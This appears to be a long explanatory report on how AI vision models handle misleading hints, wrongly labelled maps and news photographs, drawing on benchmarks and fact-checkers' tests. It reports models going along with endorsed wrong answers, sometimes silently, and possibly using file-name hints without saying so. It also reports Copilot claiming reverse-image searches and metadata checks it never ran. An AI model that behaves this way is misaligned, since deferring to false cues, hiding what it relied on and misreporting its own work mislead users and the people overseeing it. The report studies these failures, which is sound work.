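Qwen2.5-VL may be easy to mislead on this task. Without any hint, it got only half of the 100 shape questions right, and some of those may have been lucky guesses. The newer Qwen3.5-9B followed the two hints together in 24 of 48 questions about shapes and 8 of 45 about photographs with a recoloured object.

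The study also includes small runs with three models from 2026. The table shows how often each model chose the endorsed wrong answer when both hints were present, and how often it did so without mentioning either hint.

| Model | Coloured shapes | Recoloured photographs | Art style or visual similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15 of 36 (2 silently) | 2 of 49 (0 silently) | 19 of 21 (4 silently) |
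| GPT-6 Luna | 12 of 34 (6 silently) | 0 of 48 | 19 of 22 (all silently) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20 of 42 (0 silently) | Not reported | Not reported |

The numbers are too small, and the procedures too varied, to rank the models. But Claude Haiku and GPT-6 Luna almost never accepted a wrong colour for an object in a photograph, while they almost always accepted a wrong judgement about which pictures were alike. A model may go along with a suggestion mainly when it can't judge the matter confidently. If so, a user's mistaken remark about a map would mislead a model most where its knowledge of geography is weak. This inference rests on only two models, and Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't measure their confidence.

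### Asking for evidence or caution

As a possible remedy, Rahimiakbar and colleagues told models to give their visual evidence before answering and to acknowledge any hints. On 40 questions about shapes, the number of wrong answers in which Qwen2.5-VL mentioned no hint fell from six to zero, but its total number of wrong answers stayed at 39. On 65 questions about recoloured photographs, wrong answers rose from 54 to 62. Across 12 combinations of model and task, wrong answers rose in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two. Most of these differences are small, so the instructions may do little harm, but they do not reliably prevent wrong answers.

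Yan and colleagues instead told their models to be cautious and to put correctness above compliance, even if that meant questioning the request. o3 then pointed out 46% of the hidden problems, up from 31%, and GPT-4o pointed out 51%, up from 35%. Both gained 12 points on contradictions. The four small models gained between 0.3 and 10.4 points overall. This is a worthwhile gain for a sentence or two that anyone can add to a prompt, but the two best models still left about half of the problems unmentioned. Part of the gain could also come from the models objecting more often to everything, including images with nothing wrong.

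### Letting the model ask a question

The largest gains came from clarifying questions. In one version, Yan and colleagues told the models that they could either answer or ask the user a question, and in the other they required the models to ask. They counted a question as a success if it showed awareness of the hidden problem.

| Model | Ordinary request | Model may ask | How often it asked | Model must ask |
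|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31.5% | 32.8% | 13.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.4% | 58.2% | 52.4% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.5% | 53.4% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-4B | 16.7% | 11.5% | 15.7% | 46.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 10.2% | 25.2% | 64.1% | 49.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.5% | 80.3% | 91.1% | 66.9% |

Allowing GPT-4o to ask questions raised its score by almost 23 points. The same permission barely changed the score of o3, which seldom asked questions, although nearly all those it did ask were relevant. The study reports a gain for every model, but its figure for Phi-3.5-Vision seems to be based on another model's starting score. Measured from its own starting score, Phi's score fell by about five points.

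When they had to ask a clarifying question, o3 and GPT-4o both scored above 94%. This probably overstates how well they detect problems, because "You must first ask the user a clarifying question" in effect tells the model to find something to ask about, and the team didn't run the same procedure on images without problems. A model that sees conflicting brand names on a page would naturally ask which brand the user means. If the names agreed, it might still ask whether to take the brand from the title or the packaging, and the grader, which never saw the page, could have accepted that question too.

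GPT-4o's results give some reason to suspect this. Its score of 96.3% leaves only about 24 failures in 654 requests. Even if all 24 were contradictions, it must have asked an acceptable question about at least 248 of the 272 contradictions, or 91%. Yet when the team asked it directly whether there was a contradiction, it answered "yes" for only 29%. The yes/no format may have lowered that figure, since it left little room to work through the page, but a model that recognised nine in ten contradictions should still have answered "yes" for more than three in ten. InternVL's results are similar. It answered "yes" for 3% of the contradictions, but it must have asked an acceptable question about at least half of them once it could ask questions, which it did for nine in ten requests.

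The scores for forced questions also leave out how many needless questions the model asks. If 50 of an office's 1,000 requests involve a flawed image, a model that must always ask will ask staff 1,000 questions, and even at GPT-4o's rate only about 48 will concern a real flaw. People who get about 20 needless questions for every useful one may soon stop reading them. Whether the optional version would do much better depends on how often the model asks about a correct image, which the team could have measured with MMIR's unedited pages.

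Versions of the same assistant also differ in how readily they ask for information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 in a test of health conversations. It lists poorer questioning when information may be missing as one of the model's main weaknesses. An instruction to ask before answering may therefore work well with one version of ChatGPT but need testing again with the next.

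## Wrong maps

No published study appears to have planted wrong labels in maps and asked models to find them. The closest tests measure how well models read correct maps, and the scores are low enough to suggest that an assistant would often miss a single wrong label. *MapIQ* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2025) lists misleading maps among the things it didn't test. Tonglet and colleagues' collection of misleading charts includes some maps, but their faults are in the design, such as a misleading legend, not in the place names. MMIR has at least one map with a planted error, but no separate score for maps.

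### One label in five steps

Checking the label "Nigeria" on the Rio slide takes five steps:

1. Read the name, which stands beside the continent.
2. Follow the line from the name to a green shape.
3. Identify the region by its outline and position. The outline matches no country, so only the position helps. The shape has no coast, and Tumin (2026), in *State Department Map Mislabels African Countries at AIDS Conference*, placed it in the Sahara. A commenter on Language Log thought it overlapped parts of Niger but not Nigeria.
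4. Recall where Nigeria lies, which is on the Atlantic coast of West Africa.
5. Compare the two. A country with a coast can't be a shape without one.

The model can catch this wrong label just by noticing that the green shape doesn't touch the sea, without working out that the shape is mostly in Niger. If a map swapped Mali and Niger, which are neighbours and both landlocked, the model would have to recognise their outlines or exact positions. Results for one wrong label are therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on another.

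### How well models read correct maps

In *FRIEDA*, Pyo, Jiao and colleagues (2025) asked people and 11 models 500 questions about maps from 210 public documents, such as geological surveys and city plans. Every question takes several steps. In one, the reader has to use the legends of two maps to find two regions, work out where they meet and read the name of a farm there. The table gives the percentage of right answers for the three closed models, which scored highest of the 11.

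| Question about | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions that share a border | 89.0 | 32.4 | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| A region inside another | 88.1 | 35.3 | 28.5 | 21.6 |
| The same area on two maps | 89.1 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 37.0 |
| Direction | 91.8 | 71.6 | 69.3 | 56.8 |
| Distance | 78.3 | 25.3 | 27.5 | 23.1 |
| All questions | 84.9 | 38.2 | 37.2 | 31.6 |

The human scores are somewhat inflated. The team kept a question only if at least two of its three annotators gave the accepted answer, so the human average couldn't fall below 67%. The models' scores for direction are also inflated, because an answer counted as right if it was within one step of the correct direction on an eight-point compass. Random guessing would therefore be right 3 times out of 8, or 37.5%.

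Pyo and colleagues also sorted Gemini's mistakes on questions that all three annotators had answered correctly. Misreading the legend caused 25.6% of them, and failing to match two maps caused 23.8%. Another 16.5% came from confusing spatial relations, such as treating a region that only touches another as lying inside it. Picking the wrong name from the map's text caused 8.9%. If an answer had several faults, the team counted only the earliest, so errors in later steps may be more common than these figures suggest.

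*CartoMapQA* (Ung, Legaspi and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler skills separately, on street maps of San Jose, Manchester and Melbourne. The figures are percentages, except for the F1 scores in the first row.

| Skill | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the names of one kind of place (F1) | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Say what a symbol means | 82 | 81 | 72 | 69 |
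| Say what a style of line means | 41 | 38 | 44 | 36 |
| Say what a coloured or patterned area means | 39 | 38 | 23 | 31 |
| Name the two roads that cross at a marker | 60 | 34 | 35 | 23 |

Reading names is the strongest of these skills. Ung and colleagues examined half of the wrong lists from Gemini and from the best open model, and found only one or two invented names for each model. Most of the faults were misread letters or places in the wrong category, such as a fast-food outlet in a list of restaurants. Small open models do about as well on simple hand-drawn maps. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), their F1 scores for listing landmarks ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, and two of them misread "picket fence" as "picker fence". A similar slip could confuse Niger with Nigeria, since the names differ by only two letters. *MapTab* (2026) describes how small type and overlapping labels lead to early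 misreadings that spoil every later step.

None of these tests requires a model to follow a thin line from a name to a shape. The marker task comes closest, because the model has to connect a spot on the map with the right names nearby. Gemini's accuracy on this task rose from 47% on the widest views to 74% on the closest. Finding a route means following lines over longer distances, and o3's directions connected the start with the destination in only 38% of cases. *Can Large Vision Language Models Read Maps Like a Human?* (Xing, Xie and colleagues, March 2025) describes an earlier route test, MapBench, with 1,649 queries for 100 maps of places such as zoos and shopping malls. MapBench is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4o was among the strongest models it covered.

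Scale bars matter for checking a map's distances but not its labels. Ung and colleagues reviewed 50 answers from o1 and found that the model read the bar's number and unit correctly in 84% of them, but its estimates of route length were still often far off.

The only direct evidence on how well AI models identify African countries on maps is old. *Charting New Territories* (Roberts, Sheikh and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading image model, on maps of Africa with five countries shaded at a time. GPT-4V named 19 of 54 countries correctly, mostly large ones, and none when the map was upside down.

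These scores allow a rough estimate. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed about 93% of the names it should have and located 60% of the markers. If both rates carried over to a labelled map and were independent, the model would connect

0.93 × 0.60 ≈ 56%

of the names with the right spot, before any geography came into it. The Rio slide is much less crowded than a street map, and Gemini 2.5 Pro has had several successors, so the rate for that slide is probably higher today. What nobody can infer from the component skills is the false-alarm rate, because none of these tests asked a model whether a correct label was wrong.

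### When the map and the model's memory disagree

*MAPWise* (Mukhopadhyay, Rajgaria and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a test of wrong labels. It shuffled the state names on maps of the United States, so that Alabama became Montana, and asked models questions about the data on the maps. The models had to use the false names rather than object to them.

When Gemini 1.5 Flash had to list states, 47.5% of the states it listed were right on the original maps, but only 18.8% were right on the shuffled ones. Two open models had similar losses. Yes/no answers, which don't require the model to write a name, didn't get worse. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that the models often fell back on the names they remembered, despite instructions not to. This is probably part of the explanation, but Gemini's score also fell to 24.9% with invented names such as "Aquilis", so false names may simply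 make the task harder. The published scores for GPT-4o add little, because nearly all are two points above Gemini's, which suggests a mistake in the table.

If a model replaces the wrong label with the name it remembers, it may give a sensible answer about Alabama without mentioning that the state is labeled Montana on the map. The learned expectation then hides the error, even though the model had the knowledge to catch it.

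MapIQ offers weaker evidence of reliance on memory. Srivastava and colleagues made 15 changes to the design of 36 US maps, such as reversing the colours, rotating the map or removing the legend, and tested two models on the altered maps. Performance fell by an average of about 1.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3% for Qwen2-VL across the three types of map. Reversing the colours, so that light shades marked high values, lowered performance most. Removing the title affected Claude more than Qwen2-VL, and Srivastava and colleagues suggest this may be a sign that Claude depends more on prior knowledge of the subject.

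They also suspect that models do better on familiar topics, since the average score was 47.2% for maps about the environment and 37.6% for maps about crime. However, the topic scores printed for two of the seven models, Molmo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are identical to their scores for the six task types, in the same order, which looks like a copying mistake. Without those two models, the gap shrinks from 9.6 points to about 3.

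A newer result shows that models can't answer most questions about a map's data from memory. In *Toward AI-Friendly Cartography* (2026), two small models scored about 28% when the map was missing, which is what guessing would give. But memory is much more useful for positions, which are what a wrong label changes. A model can know where a state is before it sees a map of burglary rates, but not how dark the state will be.

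### Five wrong labels or one

Suppose a model catches each wrong label 40% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it flags at least one of five wrong labels is

1 − (1 − 0.40)⁵ = 1 − 0.078 ≈ 92%.

With only one wrong label on the map, the chance is 40%.

| Catch rate for each label | Map with one wrong label | Map with five wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% |
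| 40% | 40% | 92% |
| 60% | 60% | 99% |

A grossly wrong map is therefore a weak test. A journalist who uploads the Rio slide and is told it's wrong still doesn't know whether the assistant would notice one misplaced country on an otherwise good map. Even a model that misses four in five wrong labels would pass this test two times in three.

A model that flags one error may also have missed others. At a catch rate of 40%, it finds two of the five wrong labels on average and all five only about 1% of the time. A staff member who corrected only the errors the assistant mentioned would usually still present a wrong map.

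False alarms add up in the same way. If a model wrongly objects to 5% of correct labels, it has a 92% chance of objecting to at least one label on a map with 50 correct labels, again assuming the errors are independent. The correct maps in a test should therefore have as many labels as the wrong ones.

As with the six errors on the Rio slide, independence is doubtful for labels on the same map. Suppose a model catches 70% of wrong labels on maps with clear lines and 10% on maps with faint ones, and half of the maps are of each kind. The average catch rate is still 40%, but the chance of at least one flag on a map with five wrong labels is

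1 − (0.3⁵ + 0.9⁵) ÷ 2 ≈ 70%.

In the extreme case, where the model catches either every wrong label on a map or none, its chance of catching them is 40%, the same as for a single label.

Pyo and colleagues report that when a human annotator got a question wrong, the models were also wrong 84.5% of the time. But the models often failed anyway, with the three closed models wrong on 64% of all questions and the full set of 11 wrong on 79%. The tendency for the same maps to be hard for both people and models could therefore be considerable or slight, depending on which models the 84.5% covers.

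### Ways to check a map

The easiest check, uploading the whole map and asking whether anything is wrong, requires models to handle many things at once, which makes them do worse. On the same street maps, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score for listing names was 0.89 when Ung and colleagues asked about one kind of place and 0.67 when they asked about several kinds together. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.82 to 0.55. The scores for one kind and for several kinds use slightly different averages, but nearly all the models showed a drop.

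Asking label by label avoids some of this. The following procedure keeps what the model sees apart from what it remembers:

1. Crop the map to one name, its line and the shape where the line ends. Ask which shape the line reaches.
2. In a new chat, upload the whole map with all the names covered. Ask which part of the continent that shape is in, whether it touches the sea and which country is really there.
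3. In another new chat, without any image, ask where the named country is and whether it has a coast.
4. Compare the answers yourself.

For "Nigeria", good answers would be "the green shape", "in or near Niger, with no coast" and "in West Africa, on the Atlantic". The mismatch between the last two is then obvious even to someone who couldn't have found Nigeria on a map.

Nobody has tested this procedure as a whole, but an experiment by Roberts and colleagues supports asking about the geography without the picture. They asked GPT-4V to place the capitals of Europe on a grid. It put only Madrid in the right square when it could see the map, but placed every capital correctly when it had just a short description of the map, by recalling the coordinates and converting them. The better marker scores on close-up views give some support for cropping, but those views were newly drawn maps with fewer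 things on them, and enlarging a blurry screenshot adds no detail.

Putting all the steps into one long prompt seems less reliable. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told models in a single prompt to find the regions, then the places, then the values, and then to reason from them. On maps of China, GPT-4o's score for one-word answers rose from 47.5% to 60.7%, but the share of correct places in its lists fell from 53.9% to 43.5%. InternLM, a small open model, dropped from 50.5% to 29.3% on one-word answers.

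The label-by-label check is slow because it takes three questions per label, or 150 for a map with 50 labels. It makes most sense for a map with few names or for the names that matter most.

A trusted reference map gives the model the right answer, so the check no longer depends on the model's memory. But models are weak at comparing maps. On questions about whether areas on two maps were the same, GPT-5 was right 44% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 33%, compared with 89% for people. *MapVerse* (2026) found that models given several maps in one image sometimes take information from the wrong one. The reference should therefore be a separate image with the same projection (the method of flattening the globe), extent and orientation as the map being checked. Extra maps don't seem to be harmful in themselves, since adding unneeded maps from the same document barely changed the scores in FRIEDA.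 Still, a person with a good reference map can usually compare five labels faster than they can write the prompt.

A geographic database makes the comparison exact. On a map where degrees are evenly spaced, the longitude of a point follows from its distance from the left edge:

longitude = left edge + (distance from left edge ÷ width of map) × (right edge − left edge)

Suppose a map of Africa runs from 20° west to 55° east and is 1,500 pixels wide. A point 680 pixels from the left edge is at −20 + (680 ÷ 1,500) × 75 = 14° east. If the same calculation for the height gives 18° north, the point is in Niger, and a program with a file of national borders will reject the label "Nigeria". Other projections need different formulas, which mapping software can apply.

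The model shouldn't estimate the coordinates itself unless its accuracy at this has been tested. GPT-4V's estimates for points on maps of Africa were wrong by 6,703 km on average, compared with 1,309 km for Europe. Even with the map projection that suited it best, the average error for Africa was 2,796 km. Nigeria is only about 1,100 km from north to south, so a check based on estimates like these would reject most correct labels. Newer models are probably better, but there seems to be no published test of one using a database to check labels.

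Checking a single point can also miss an error. On the Rio slide, a point in the middle of the real Uganda might well fall inside the shape labelled Uganda, even though the borders are wrong. To catch this, the program has to compare whole areas, for example by dividing the area the drawn shape and the real country share by the area they cover together. The result is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The program will also reject a correct label if it looks up the wrong place of the same name. Gaza, as a Language Log commenter pointed out, is both a province of Mozambique and a territory on the Mediterranean.

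### When "wrong" depends on the source or the date

Some labels are right by one standard and wrong by another. Moroccan maps show Western Sahara as part of Morocco, while many maps made elsewhere show it separately. Where a continent ends can also depend on convention. In a Language Log discussion of the Rio slide, commenters disagreed about where Africa ends, and one argued from geology that Sinai, Israel and Lebanon could count as part of it.

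Whether a border on a map is wrong depends on the date the map is meant to show. A map from 2010 that shows Sudan and South Sudan as one country is correct, because South Sudan became independent in 2011, but the same borders would be an error on a map of current grants. A model that sees only the image may have no way to tell whether a map is old or current, and if it flags the old one, that is a false alarm.

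Someone who checks such a map should therefore put the standard in the prompt, for example "Check these borders against the United Nations map for 2026" or "This map shows Africa in 2010". Researchers testing an assistant should either leave out disputed borders or write down in advance which source and date they will use. If the prompt names no standard, the best answer to a map of Morocco that includes Western Sahara is that the border is disputed, and a scorer who accepts only "right" or "wrong" would mark that answer as a miss.

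## What journalists and fact-checkers found with public chatbots

Journalists and fact-checkers have tested chatbots on pictures from the news, usually with web search available. They mostly asked whether a picture was genuine or where it came from, and none planted a factual error in an image, so their results are only indirect evidence of whether chatbots notice errors in maps and slides. The tests do show how chatbots handle pictures that really circulated, including when they search for the answer online.

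### Ten press photographs

Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven chatbots ten photographs that agency photojournalists had taken at news events, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025). The chatbots were two versions of ChatGPT (o4-mini-high and GPT-5 Thinking), Perplexity, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The team asked whether each photograph was real, who took it, where and when. A fact-checker could find all this fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture online.

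An answer counted as a success only if it gave the right place, date and photographer. Of the 280 answers, 14 (5%) did. GPT-5 succeeded just over a quarter of the time. The article doesn't give the number of queries per chatbot, but if the team divided them evenly, each chatbot answered 40. GPT-5 would then have produced about 11 of the 14 successes, and the other six chatbots together about three in 240 answers.

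Requiring the photographer's name makes this a hard standard. The chatbots found the place most often, then the date, then the photographer, and someone who only wants to check a caption may not need the name. But a mistake about the place often made the rest of the answer wrong too. Grok identified several clues that a photograph of a flood came from Spain, such as a car's number plate, but gave too much weight to the words "Venice Beach" on someone's shirt and placed the flood in Venice, Italy. Perplexity got everything right about the same photograph, its only success in ten.

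Most of the chatbots recognised the Vatican in a photograph of Pope Leo XIV but mistook him for an earlier pope, usually Francis, so they gave the wrong date and photographer. The Tow Center suspects this happened because models have far fewer pictures of Leo to learn from. If so, the chatbots relied on what they had learned to expect instead of the face in the picture, much as models do when they count four legs on a five-legged dog.

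All ten photographs were real, so calling any of them AI-generated was an error. Every chatbot made this error at least once, and o4-mini-high made it for six of the photographs. The test can't show how often the chatbots would recognise a fake, and a chatbot that called every picture real would have made no such errors. Sometimes a chatbot called a downloaded photograph AI-generated and a screenshot of it real, or the reverse.

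Some answers described checks that never took place. When the team asked about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, Copilot replied that it had extracted the file's metadata and searched Google Lens, TinEye and Yandex. It concluded that "John Smith" had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The screenshot the team had uploaded contained no such metadata. A chatbot's claim to have run a check, such as comparing a map with an atlas, is therefore weak evidence that it did.

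The chatbots were better at finding clues. Most of them could read out-of-focus signs in a photograph of a Los Angeles protest, which helped them identify the exact spot. Columbia Journalism Review also cites an investigation by Bellingcat, which specialises in online evidence, where three ChatGPT models outperformed Google Lens at working out where photographs were taken. This skill can help with unpublished pictures, because a reverse image search has nothing to match them with.

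### Searching with words instead of the picture

A reverse image search turns a picture's colours, shapes and textures into a kind of fingerprint and looks for a match in a database. The chatbots in the Tow Center's test mostly described the picture in words, searched the web for those words and refined the search. A description can fit many pictures. For example, o4-mini-high mistook an earthquake-damaged kitchen in Morocco for a shelled kitchen in Ukraine because both had a partly collapsed ceiling. GPT-5 sometimes returned links to pages with the exact picture, which may explain its better results. Research modes that search for longer produced more answers, but not necessarily more correct ones.

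Searching with words also makes a failed search hard to interpret. GPT-5 called a Reuters photograph from Gaza AI-generated partly because it had found no copy at a news outlet or photo agency. Suppose that a chatbot's search finds a real press photograph 30% of the time and never finds a fake one at a reputable outlet. If half of the pictures it checks are fake, the chance that a picture is fake after a failed search is

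0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 59%,

barely higher than the 50% before the search.

Web search works much better when the claim is in words. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, to write 30 questions based on recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The chatbots debunked about three-quarters of the stories on average and did better than ordinary search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all the chatbots rejected the premise. None of the questions involved an image, so the chatbots could search for each claim directly and find articles that contradicted it.

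Even a search that starts from the picture can mislead a model if it retrieves a page about something else. Google Lens, an image search tool, can show an AI-written summary of its results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, used it to search with screenshots from misleading videos that the charity had already checked (*Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, 2025). For at least ten of the videos, the summaries failed to identify the footage as inauthentic or repeated false claims about it. Identical searches sometimes gave contradictory results, according to Full Fact's annual report (2026). One summary described a black car wrapped around a tree when the image showed something else, apparently because Google had matched the image to a fact check about different footage on the same topic.

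A similar mix-up may explain an error after a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon in England. A Google Lens summary called an AI-generated picture of the attack a "still from a BBC news report", according to Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train*. The summary linked to a real BBC article about the attack, but coverage of the attack doesn't show that the picture is genuine.

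### Full Fact's trial in 2026

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking chatbots about claims its reporters were checking. Just before publishing an article, the reporters wrote a neutral question of the kind a reader might ask and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT, then asked again once the article was online. They identified 39 major errors in the first five months.

The published list has 33 cases from before the articles appeared and six from afterwards, so the 39 errors are cases, not individual wrong answers. Several models went wrong in some of the cases. Counting each model separately gives 67 wrong answers:

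| Model | Wrong answers before the article | Wrong answers after it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 23 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 7 |

At least 27 of the 33 earlier cases involved a picture or video. In about half of these, a model accepted AI-generated or edited material as real, such as an image of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight from which a passenger was nearly sucked out. In most of the others, a model got the place, event or date wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok, for example, mistook a video of Spanish football fans for one of a protest in Albania. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro called real footage of a market fire AI-generated.

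These counts don't give an error rate, because Full Fact doesn't report how many questions it asked. If it asked all five models about only the 33 cases on the list, they would have given 165 answers before publication, and 60 wrong ones would be 36%. But Full Fact published more than 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, which is about 310 in five months. If it asked all five models about that many claims, they would have given about 1,550 answers, and the error rate would be about 4%. The true rate could be anywhere in this range, or outside it if some models received fewer questions than others. The table can't rank the models either, because they may not have received the same number of questions.

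OpenAI and Google both objected to the method. Full Fact reached the models through an API, a connection for software developers, and OpenAI pointed out that this isn't the ChatGPT most people use. OpenAI also noted that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. This second objection is serious, because a model that can't open the link may never receive the picture. Asked about an AI-generated image of a political rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified it as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT as a car boot sale. These answers are so far from the subject that the models may not have had the picture at all. If so, they should have said they couldn't see it, but their wrong answers would be weak evidence of how well they read images.

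Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when most of the fact checks were presumably online. The website may have done better because it uses a better model, or because it could find those fact checks.

### Before and after a correction appears online

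A published article can help chatbots correct their mistakes. In the second round of questions, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer after Full Fact published its article. Grok also corrected its answer about a fake picture of burning ambulances, and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected its answer about a confrontation in the House of Commons that never happened. Both cited Full Fact's articles. But Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a photograph from the Artemis II space mission. Grok corrected a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

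A correct answer after the article was published mainly shows that the chatbot found the article and matched it to the question. The first round is more relevant to someone with a new slide, because nobody has written about that slide yet.

### Individual cases

The news agency AFP has reported several errors in detail. While people in the Philippines were looking for Elizaldy Co, a former lawmaker facing corruption charges, a picture appeared to show him in Portugal. They asked Google's AI Mode whether it was real, and it said yes. AFP's journalists traced the picture to a web developer who had made it "for fun" with Google's own image generator (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025, *AI's blind spot*). In another case, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot both accepted a picture of a torchlit protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir as real, though someone had made it with Gemini.

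Chatbots also misidentified real photographs. In August 2025, social media users asked Grok about an AFP photograph of Mariam Dawwas, a starving nine-year-old girl in Gaza City. Grok identified her as a Yemeni child photographed in 2018. A French lawmaker who had posted the picture was then accused of spreading disinformation, according to AFP's *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025). Grok eventually corrected its answer after users objected, but the next day it placed the photograph in Yemen again. Correcting a chatbot in one conversation doesn't normally change the underlying model, so the next user can get the same wrong answer.

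Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral AI, also wrongly placed the photograph in Yemen, even though Mistral had trained it partly on AFP's articles.

These cases show that chatbots make such errors, but not how often. AFP wrote about these answers because they were wrong, and correct identifications of photographs rarely make the news.

Chatbots did much better in a Czech test. In April 2026, the science desk of the public broadcaster Czech Television gave free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude ten real photographs and ten AI-generated pictures. ČT24's *TEST* describes the chatbots as very successful, and Grok made no mistakes. Unlike the Tow Center's test, this one included both fakes and real photographs as controls. However, the journalists had named the files "True" and "False". Only Grok mentioned the names, but the others could have used them without saying so,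 as models often do with hints. Some of the fakes also had a visible watermark, which the chatbots recognised even when most of it had been cropped away.

Grok therefore had a perfect score in Prague and the most errors on Full Fact's list. The file names may explain part of the difference, but the Czech journalists also uploaded the pictures, while Full Fact sent links. The Czech journalists' advice to use neutral wording fits the earlier evidence about leading questions. The chatbots did best when asked whether a picture was real or AI-generated. When asked for proof that it was fake, or proof that it was real, they tried to provide it and became less accurate.

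### Repeated questions and newer models

All of these tests are difficult to repeat exactly. Full Fact requested "ChatGPT 5" and "Grok 4" without specifying a version, so a later tester couldn't be sure of getting the same model. Search results also change, sometimes because the test itself has become news. A single answer per picture doesn't show how much the answers vary from day to day.

Full Fact has since started a larger project, described in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in which staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The test ran from mid-July 2026 and covered Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* (2026). That makes roughly 7,700 answers (22 questions × 5 chatbots × 70 days). Many were accurate, but some changed from one day to the next. When Full Fact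 asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models correctly answered 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, on some days and 2022 on others.

The questions were about public facts, such as voter ID and asylum support, not about images. No newsroom seems to have published a test of image checking with the models of autumn 2026. The results from 2025 probably understate how well current chatbots perform, especially if more of them can now search with the picture itself, but nobody has measured by how much.

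### A genuine picture can contain a false fact

The photograph of the Rio slide is real even though the map is false, so the right answer to "Is this real?" is yes. A user who wants the facts checked has to ask about them.

Tracing an image's source and noticing an error in it also need different evidence. In Full Fact's trial, four of the five models mistook footage of a September 2025 march for a march by the same movement in May 2026. Two marches can look alike, and a model may have to find the original post or article to tell them apart. But a model can recognise that a map showing Nigeria without a coast is wrong from the picture and ordinary knowledge of geography, without tracing its source. The Tow Center's 5% therefore doesn't estimate how often a chatbot would catch a wrong label. Finding a photographer's name may well be harder, but a chatbot that does it perfectly could still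 miss the label.

A model that checks a map could make some of the same kinds of mistake. A chatbot can base its answer on one misleading detail, as Grok did with the shirt, or mistake a less familiar face for a familiar one.

### What a watermark check can answer

A watermark check can show which company's tools were involved in a picture, but not whether the picture is accurate, because generators mark accurate and inaccurate pictures alike. A positive result also doesn't prove that AI invented the scene. Google's watermark, SynthID, marks pictures that Google's AI tools generated or altered, according to the association of European public broadcasters (EBU, 2026). An accurate map that someone brightened with those tools could therefore test positive.

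Google made its watermark check widely available in Gemini, Chrome and Google Search between late 2025 and 2026. Anyone can now upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether AI made it. If the watermark had survived, this check could have given the right answer about the picture of Elizaldy Co. A chatbot can therefore become much better at recognising its own company's fakes without getting any better at reading pictures, so a higher score on authenticity questions wouldn't show that it had become better at finding wrong labels.

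A negative result also doesn't reliably show that a picture isn't AI-generated. Reuters tested Meta's checker on 40 pictures from Meta's own generator, and it recognised all of them. When the journalists cropped the pictures to between a third and a half of their original size, it missed 22 of them (55%). Meta replied that heavy cropping can remove the signal and that the checker was only a preview. The EBU found that SynthID's checker failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google-made picture. This matters for slides because audiences often photograph them.

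In August 2026, Indicator, a news site that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 providers of AI tools. They found no dedicated public checker for seven of them. Only one of the other six had a checker that recognised every test image from its own company's generator.

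## Asking a model to check its own or another model's output

Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* describes a test from August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, in which the model was asked to draw a timeline of all the US presidents. The picture included a president called "EDWARD WIERDL". GPT-5 acknowledged that the timeline contained "incorrect and fictional names" and offered to do better. The second version omitted Wierdl but had new mistakes, such as a recent president called "TRUMPP JOE". The blogger ran out of time after the eighth version.

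GPT-5 had checked its own output. Lack of knowledge probably wasn't the problem, because it produced a perfect list of the US states with their capitals and areas when the blogger asked for one as text. On the map it drew, however, North Dakota was labeled "MOROTA" and Florida "FEORDA". A commenter suggested that the system draws lettering as shapes that look like text rather than as words.

Detecting an error and repairing it are separate tasks, and GPT-5 only partly detected the errors in its picture and failed to repair them. It's unclear whether it had read the names in the picture or was giving a warning that would apply to most pictures of this kind. The new version fixed one name but garbled others, as a fresh drawing would.

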